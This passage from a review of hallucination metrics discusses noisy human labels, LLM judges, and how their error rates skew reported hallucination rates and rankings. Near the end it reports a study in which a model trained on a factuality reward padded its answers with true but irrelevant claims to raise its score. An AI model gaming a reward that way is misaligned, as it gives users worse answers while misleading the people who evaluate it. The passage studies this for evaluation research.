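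When the two models agreed with each other but not with the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 on SummEval (87%). With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons before they decided, which may have swayed them. The counts are consistent with this. The adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases where both models reported a hallucination that the label denied, but in only 27 of 40 where both found nothing wrong with a summary labeled as hallucinated. A phrase quoted as evidence of a hallucination is persuasive, but it's also easy to check against the article, so the models may simply have been right. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination, which may have been stricter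 than the original annotators'.

The tie-breaking rule favoured the models as well. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the final label. When the two models agreed, one adjudicator's vote was enough to give their label a majority. The paper doesn't report how many cases went to a vote.

The blind experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues sided with the models in 46% of disputes. That figure comes from weaker models and mostly from other kinds of text, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reasons. Hiding the reasons from half of the adjudicators would directly measure the effect of seeing them.

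### Overall labels and the strict rule

Most benchmarks give each text one label, usually under a rule that a single unsupported sentence makes the text unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether annotators apply this rule or accept a text when most of it is right.

The researchers had five open models judge every sentence separately, giving 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one. The strict rule is the minimum of these verdicts, and the alternative is their average. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. They then measured which of the two correlated better with the overall label. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five judges.

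| Benchmark | Texts | Minimum | Average | Judges for which the average did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval summaries | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people's labels track the average sentence score, and they call this tendency averaging bias. Their test depends on accurate sentence verdicts. If annotators follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unsupported, and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum score correlates perfectly with their labels. The average correlates slightly less well, at 0.95 for three-sentence texts in which 90% of sentences are supported. But if the judge wrongly flags one sentence in a fully supported text of that length, the minimum drops from 1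 to 0, while the average falls by only a third. Under the paper's own formulas, a judge that mislabels 10% of the sentences in this example lowers the correlation to 0.586 for the minimum and 0.592 for the average, so the average correlates slightly better even though every annotator followed the strict rule.

The researchers therefore calculated how much judge error each benchmark could tolerate, and estimated the actual error by labelling 25 texts from each by hand. On AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5%. The judges' estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but all five confidence intervals extended past the limit, to between 22% and 26%. On AggreFact-Other, three of the five intervals extended past the limit. The main text says that every interval stays below the limit, but the appendix contradicts this.

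The two benchmarks with the clearest results have other problems. HaluEval's summary labels, like those for its questions and dialogues, are not human judgments. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of short answers and similar texts, about two sentences long. In the sample of 25 texts, the annotator could not check 33 of the 61 sentences because they were fragments or unclear. That left 28 sentences, about one per text, and the minimum and average are the same when a text has only one sentence. Much of the difference between the two on this benchmark probably comes from the judges' verdicts on fragments.

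More direct evidence comes from a manual check. The researchers picked out texts with a "faithful" label in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the faithful texts in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. An annotator then reread the sentences that all five had flagged, in up to 25 texts per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Flagged sentences reread | Confirmed as unsupported |
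|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval summaries | 27 | 24 (89%) |

Some of these are plain factual errors. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said they were six games from winning the title. Others are scraps of web text, such as a "CLICK HERE" link to more football news. An annotator who ignored the link was probably judging the summary's content rather than averaging over its sentences.

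A follow-up test used TofuEval and MSumBench, two datasets with human labels for individual sentences. The researchers split each sentence into about five smaller claims and had the same judges check them. The average did better than the minimum for all five judges on both datasets, by 0.03 to 0.16, and a manual check confirmed errors in 9 of 20 disputed sentences. This is better evidence than the HaluEval result because the labels are human. But the researchers report no error rate for the judges on these smaller claims, and the minimum is especially sensitive to mistakes when each sentence has about five verdicts.

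The confirmed cases show that some texts labeled "faithful" contain unsupported statements, but not why annotators chose that label. They may have averaged over the whole text, or they may have meant to apply the strict rule and overlooked an error, such as one wrong number. Showing annotators the unsupported sentence and asking whether they stand by their label would distinguish these explanations.

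Either way, the effect on the metrics' scores is the same. If annotators accept the Velling Bridge reply despite its wrong year, Q² is scored as right for making the same error, and MiniCheck is scored as wrong if it correctly rejects the reply.

### Short replies and answers

Both of these 2026 studies work mainly with summaries. Those in QAGS-C and SummEval average 49 and 63 words, drawn from articles of more than 350 words, and those in DiverSumm average more than eight sentences. A one-sentence chatbot reply has no other sentences to average over, but the follow-up test suggests that people can still accept a sentence with one wrong detail, so they may miss a wrong date in a reply that also gives a name and a place. Errors are more likely to be missed in long answers to questions because, like summaries, they contain several sentences.

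Short texts can have labelling errors too. BEGIN's replies are brief, yet it had the highest error rate of the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues checked. That rate comes from 160 examples in the early release, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the later, larger one. A model's stated reasons may influence adjudicators, and because this possibility comes from the procedure, it should apply to any kind of text.

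### Mistakes and real disagreement

An annotator who overlooks a wrong date will usually change the label once someone points it out. Careful annotators can also disagree because the text or the labeling rule allows two readings. Correcting the label makes sense only when the annotator missed something. When two readings are possible, a metric that disagrees with the recorded label still agrees with some annotators.

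In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts initially agreed on 75.7% of 222 difficult examples (kappa 0.486). After discussing the examples they disagreed on, they agreed on 93.2% (kappa 0.851). About 69% of the changes were from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one expert had noticed a problem that the other had missed. Most of the initial disagreement was therefore due to oversight, although discussion can also produce agreement because one expert persuades the other.

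Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, kept ambiguous labels separate from wrong ones. They collected 1,749 claims, each with a source document, from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged every claim. If a model disputed the label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks, two of the researchers read that reasoning. They counted the label as wrong if both found the reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable. They reviewed 344 claims in this way, at about four minutes each:

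- 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of all the claims).
- 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).
- In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong.

The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the claims in the first round, so they re-examined 171 of them to separate mistakes from real disagreements. The most common source of ambiguity was missing or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by wording with several meanings (30%). In one example, the claim referred to the "Red Devils" and the document only to "United". A reader who knows that both can mean Manchester United will call the claim supported, but another reader may not. Other cases involved rounding, such as whether "1000" is supported by "1000.3".

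Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of nine models. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version fell from second to fifth. Its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, but other models gained more, including OpenAI's o1, which rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous claims alone, far below a coin flip. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label such claims by slightly different rules. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter this group only if a similar model had disputed its label, so another strong model would often dispute it too. The same selection raises the scores on the cleaned set. The researchers left the four models that flagged claims out of the ranking, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if strong models make the same errors. They also warn against applying the combined 16%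 rate to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered out many unclear claims beforehand.

Another approach is to settle the rules first and treat the remaining disagreement as real. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot on about 50 examples, a revision of the guidelines, and then five independent labels for each example. All five annotators chose different labels about 1% of the time, which is presented in the paper as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and a rule that is vague at one boundary would split annotators between two labels rather than five.

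How often people agree depends heavily on what they have to check. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified correct answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98. The two annotators of Valjakka and colleagues, who sometimes had to search for evidence themselves, had a kappa of 0.808. For TRIVIA+, the benchmark Chen and colleagues built in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, people compared each sentence of an answer with retrieved text that averaged 9,300 characters, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.46. A metric with a kappa of 0.6 would be well below human agreement in the first study but above it for TRIVIA+, though differences in the labels and the mix of answers also affect these figures.

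### A clearer rubric

Better instructions remove some of the disagreement between annotators. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model has been given. Two people judged which items on these lists were invented, and their kappa on the first attempt was 0.532. The researchers then rewrote the rubric to distinguish unsupported additions from paraphrases, implied requirements and small differences in wording, and kappa was 0.746 on a second batch of 113 items.

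The rewritten rubric probably explains much of the increase, but the second batch contained different items, and the annotators had more practice by then. A fairer test would have two groups of annotators label the same items, one using the old rubric and the other using the new one.

Higher agreement also doesn't mean that the rubric measures the right thing. The published version counts an item as invented only if its type of requirement appears nowhere in the prompt, the response or the list of correct instructions. If the prompt asks for five paragraphs and the list gives three, the item passes. This works for that system because a separate score records the mistake. Applied to the Velling Bridge reply, a similar rule would accept 1952 because the source gives an opening year. People could apply the rule very consistently and still produce labels that are useless for detecting wrong dates.

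Gressel and colleagues revised the instructions for the LLM judge as well as for the human annotators. The judge's kappa with the agreed human labels rose from 0.441 to 0.705 after they rewrote its prompt. Both figures come from the same 113 items, so the second may overstate how well the new prompt would work on other items.

### A benchmark with realistic label noise

Wrong labels also affect detectors trained on them. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but annotators make most of their mistakes on the same kinds of text. For example, they are more likely to miss a wrong date in a long document than a wrong name in a short one. A detector trained on their labels can learn to accept the hallucinations that annotators often miss.

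TRIVIA+ lets researchers study how labelling errors affect hallucination detectors. It contains 3,224 answers by three language models to questions that come with reference text, some of it as long as 94,000 characters. People labelled each answer up to six times, and 35% of the answers are hallucinated. Chen and colleagues also supply three sets of training labels with deliberate errors, in which the chance of an error depends on the example. Researchers can train a detector on these labels and test it on the carefully checked ones, so repeating the errors doesn't raise its score. In their experiments, errors that depended on the example hurt detectors significantly, unlike random errors. An LLM judge, which needs no training labels, was competitive with the trained detectors.

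Language models can also help correct some labeling errors. Nahum and colleagues flipped the training labels that contradicted their models' high-confidence predictions, which improved the detectors trained on the data by up to 4%. Flipping the same number of labels at random did not produce a similar improvement.

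## From agreement on single responses to error rates and system rankings

People who run a hallucination metric usually want to know how often a system hallucinates, or which of two systems hallucinates less. They usually run the metric on many responses and report the share it flags. That share can be far from the true rate even when the metric agrees well with human labels on single responses.

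Take a metric that catches 90% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. If 20 of every 100 responses are hallucinated, the metric flags 18 of those and 12 of the other 80, so it reports a rate of 30%. If a better system hallucinates in only 10 of every 100, the metric reports 22.5%. The true rate has halved, but the reported rate has fallen by only a quarter. With π as the true rate,

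reported rate = 0.90π + 0.15(1 − π) = 0.15 + 0.75π

A system that never hallucinated would still have a reported hallucination rate of 15%. The reported rate equals the true rate only when the true rate is 60%, because the missed hallucinations and false alarms then cancel out.

Precision, the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, also falls as systems improve. It drops from 60% to 24% when the true hallucination rate drops from 20% to 5%.

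### Correcting with known error rates

Anyone who knows the metric's two error rates can solve the equation for π:

π = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the first system this gives (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.20, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

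The correction assumes that the metric makes errors at the same rates on every system, and it can make comparisons worse when those rates differ. Suppose two systems both hallucinate 10% of the time, and the metric catches 90% of the hallucinations from each. The second system paraphrases its sources more, so the metric wrongly flags 25% of its sound responses, compared with 15% for the first. The reported rates are then 22.5% for the first system and 31.5% for the second. Correcting both with the first system's error rates gives 10% and 22%. This widens the false gap from 9 points to 12, because the formula divides the difference between the reported rates by 0.75 (90% minus 15%). A weaker metric has a smaller divisor, which widens the gap more.

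### Reported rates from five evaluators

Godbole and Jia tested how far the error rates reported by automatic evaluators are from those based on human labels. They used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim, and split one of them, RAGTruth, into its four parts. They used the same five evaluators as in their tests of wording overlap.

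The best two, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialist questions, GPT-4-turbo caught 53% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B caught 67% and wrongly flagged 47%. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 60% on this dataset, but the hallucination rates measured with them would differ widely.

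Evaluators with equal scores can err in opposite directions. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa both had a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Human annotators found an unsupported claim in 49% of one system's summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% of them and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%. The errors on single claims were smaller, about 12 or 13 points in each direction, but they accumulate when one flagged claim fails a whole summary.

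The question-answering part of RAGTruth shows the false-alarm problem from the worked example. The table gives the share of claims in each system's answers that people or an evaluator marked as unsupported.

| System | People | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.0% | 22.8% | 24.5% |
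| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% |

The table also shows that an evaluator's error rates vary between systems. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2% of Llama-2-70B's claims, but at most 3.6 percentage points of that can be correct, so it wrongly flagged at least 23% of the supported claims. For GPT-4, it wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the supported claims. Its false positive rate was at least five times higher for Llama-2-70B than for GPT-4 on answers to the same kind of question, so no single pair of error rates can correct the figures for both systems.

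### What recalibration achieved

Godbole and Jia tried three ways to improve Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates on RAGTruth. They based each adjustment on human labels for one system's claims, then measured the error on the other five systems. The first method applied the correction formula. The other two moved the evaluator's threshold, one to make the reported rate match the human rate on the labelled system and the other to maximise balanced accuracy on that system. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

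| Texts | No adjustment | Correction formula | Threshold set to match the rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The correction formula made the estimates worse on three of the four sets. Much of the added error came from calibrating on systems that made very few mistakes. Calibrating on GPT-3.5-turbo's CNN and Daily Mail summaries, in which 0.8% of claims were unsupported, gave an average error of 65.6 points on the other systems. At a rate of 0.8%, 500 claims would include about four unsupported ones, far too few to estimate recall. Calibrating on any of the Llama or Mistral models instead reduced the average error to between 1.8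 and 2.4 points, lower than without the correction. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest mistakes.

Setting the threshold to match the rate worked on all four sets, although in theory it is exact only for systems with the same true rate as the labelled system. Suppose a stricter threshold gives the metric in the worked example a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The estimated rate is then 20% for a system with a true rate of 20%. For a system with a true rate of 5%, the estimate is 8.75%, which is still too high but much closer than the original threshold's 18.75%.

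Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy did badly because, when unsupported claims are rare, catching a few more of them can raise that score even if the threshold also wrongly flags many supported claims. A threshold chosen to score well on a benchmark can therefore give a poor estimate of the error rate.

### Ranking systems

If a metric's error rates are the same for every system, it ranks the systems correctly even when every hallucination rate it reports is wrong, because more hallucination always means more flags. But the differences it reports between systems are smaller than the true ones. In the worked example, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5, which takes more responses to distinguish from chance.

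Error rates do vary, and Godbole and Jia measured the effect on rankings. For each pair of systems, they tested for a statistically significant difference in error rate, once using the human labels and once using the evaluator's verdicts. They counted a pair as wrongly ordered if only one of the two tests found a difference. Over eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average. The paper reports 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, but the figures in its tables average about 23%.

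Almost none of these errors were reversed rankings. Of GPT-4-turbo's 24 errors across the eight datasets, 14 were significant differences that the human labels didn't support and 10 were significant differences that it missed. A footnote in the paper reports that no evaluator ever reversed a significant difference, although one table records a single reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on question answering. Borderline disagreements also count as errors, such as when the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the evaluator's verdicts give 0.06.

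An automatic metric can mislead a developer choosing between two models if it shows a large difference in error rates where human labels show little. On ExpertQA, people found unsupported claims at nearly the same rate in two GPT-4-based systems, 22.1% and 20.3%, but the rates based on Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were 74.8% and 18.7%.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic verdicts

Researchers who have some human labels for the system they are studying can avoid relying on error rates from elsewhere. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a small random sample and the metric judges both that sample and a much larger set:

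estimate = human rate in the sample + (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 200 responses and find 45 hallucinated, or 22.5%. The metric flags 32% of the same 200 responses but only 30% of 10,000 others. The sample probably contains slightly more hallucinations than usual, so we lower the estimate by the 2-point difference, to 20.5%. Subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels out the metric's tendency to flag too much.

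A later version, PPI++, multiplies the term in brackets by a weight. The weight is near 1 for a good metric and near 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate depends almost entirely on the human count. For the metric in the worked example, the best weight at a true rate of 20% is 0.57.

The next table compares the methods for that metric, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels from the system under study and unlimited automatic verdicts. The margins come from the standard variance formulas.

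| Method | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 |
| Correction formula, with error rates estimated from the 200 labels | ±6.4 |
| PPI | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 |

The correction formula does worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 350 human labels without the metric, which saves a useful number of labels but is far from replacing them. The metric agrees with people on 86% of these responses, so even fairly high agreement adds only moderately to the precision of a small human sample.

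Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes needs an accuracy above about 85% on each, even in the most favourable case, where half of the responses are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

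They prefer the correction formula because it still works when the true rate changes. PPI assumes that the metric's average error is the same in the human-labelled sample and the large set. If the sample comes from a system that hallucinates half the time, the metric in the worked example overstates the rate by only 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 points from the metric's estimate for a system with a true rate of 20% gives 27.5%, while the correction formula gives 20%. But this advantage disappears if the metric's error rates also change from one system to the next, as they did on RAGTruth. Labelling a random sample of the evaluated system's own responses avoids both problems. Most PPI methods for evaluating AI also assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The paper extends PPI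 to rankings where the choice of the next pair to compare depends on the votes so far.

### Comparing two models with one set of labels

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them would avoid the expense of labelling a separate sample for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, so the study concerns accuracy in general, but the arithmetic is the same for hallucination. The table shows how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

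| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, both the raw verdicts and the shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The correction made the error much larger. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the confidence interval, −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful.

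This happened because the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. J is 0.75 for the metric in the worked example and 0 for guessing. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any mismatch.

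PPI++ correctly estimated the direction of the gap in biology but overstated its size by about 10 points. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, it gave nearly the same estimate, +13.7. Because both judges are weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human-verified sample, so an unrepresentative sample most likely caused the error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting any corrected comparison. This check was not enough in the maths results. The interval for the difference in J included zero, which seemed to justify using the same error rates for both models, but correcting with shared rates still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

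### Model size, tuning and decoding across 37 models

Kulkarni and colleagues used hallucination metrics in the usual way, without new human labels, to study what makes models hallucinate less. They generated answers to TruthfulQA and replies to FaithDial conversations with 37 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They then scored these outputs with the metrics they had tested against human labels on BEGIN and HaluEval.

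The metrics gave different results on whether larger models did better. Knowledge-BERTScore scores sometimes got worse as models grew, while the LLM judge's scores improved. The Critic's scores moved in opposite directions on TruthfulQA and FaithDial. Kulkarni and colleagues write that only the judge consistently detected an effect of size, but in their table of significance tests, ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU, UniEval's groundedness evaluator and Q² also had p-values below 0.05 on both datasets. These tests show only that groups of models of different sizes scored differently, so a significant result can mean that larger models did worse. The groups also contained different model families. Both models under a billion parameters were OPT models from 2022, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from age or training.

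Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. Refusals lowered their Knowledge-BERTScore, since a refusal has little in common with any source passage, but the Critic and the judge rated the models favourably. The metrics therefore supported opposite conclusions about whether these models hallucinated. If only false or unsupported claims count as hallucinations, the Critic and the judge scored the refusals correctly, but this doesn't show which metrics are more accurate on other responses.

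The study cannot show which metric is right about the effect of model size, because nobody labelled the TruthfulQA and FaithDial outputs. The judge had the best record on BEGIN and HaluEval, which is some reason to trust it here. But its error rates may differ between small and large models, as the evaluators' error rates did on RAGTruth. If it wrongly flags clumsy but accurate replies, and small models write more of them, it will show an improvement with size even if the true hallucination rate stays the same. Having people label a few hundred responses from a small model and a large one would test this directly.

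The metrics agreed more on the other two questions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a significant effect on all nine metrics for TruthfulQA and on seven for FaithDial. Greedy decoding and beam search, which favour the most probable text, generally scored better than methods that pick words partly at random, except on BERTScore and Knowledge-BERTScore for FaithDial. Agreement among such different metrics is stronger evidence than the result of any single one, although they could still share a bias, for instance towards plain wording close to the source.

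### Outputs selected or trained to score well

Agreement figures usually come from outputs that were not selected using the metric. Suppose a developer uses the metric from the worked example to filter responses and shows users only those that pass. Of every 100 responses, 70 pass, and 2 of those are hallucinated. The filter has cut the true hallucination rate from 20% to about 3%. But the metric would now report a rate of zero, and its recall on the remaining responses is also zero, because it missed every hallucination that remains.

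A model trained on a metric's scores can learn to produce more of whatever the metric wrongly rewards. Developers already train models this way. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), for example, part of the reward comes from a language model that checks whether evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards based on VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims in a response and compares each with web search results. The basic reward was roughly the share of claims that were supported, calculated as F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. They then tried adding a reward for detail, which grows with F, or one for relevance, which is given when an LLM judge rates the new response above the original model's. The table shows averages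 over six benchmarks. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's response above the original's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per response | Unsupported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
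| Supported share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model trained with the detail reward had the best factuality scores and the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Even if VeriScore labeled every one of those claims correctly, the response would still be a poor answer.

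The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50% with little loss in the factuality score. The win rate is not fully independent of the reward, since both come from a language model comparing the response with the original model's, though the researchers used a different judge for each. They also measured the factuality gain with VeriScore, the same metric used in training but in a different implementation, and had no people check the results. The experiment shows that a model can raise its factuality score while giving worse answers, but not how much of the rise reflects fewer false claims.

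Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated this training method and four others. None did substantially better than the original model on a common set of tests. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37% against the original model's 35%, but its responses contained only 0.6 claims on average. The repeat of Chen and colleagues' method used a tenth of the published training steps, so it doesn't refute their result. It is also weak evidence that training increases irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, at the low end of the range for models that wrote long answers.

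To check VeriScore, two of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims from the original model and the five trained ones without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those figures applied to the biographies, the share of true claims from the original model would be about 57% rather than the reported 35%. VeriScore rarely accepted a false claim, even from the trained models. But the repeat of the Chen method used so little training that it had barely raised the model's reward, so the check provides little evidence about a model that has learned to score well. Getting that evidence would require people to label a fresh sample of claims from the fully trained model.
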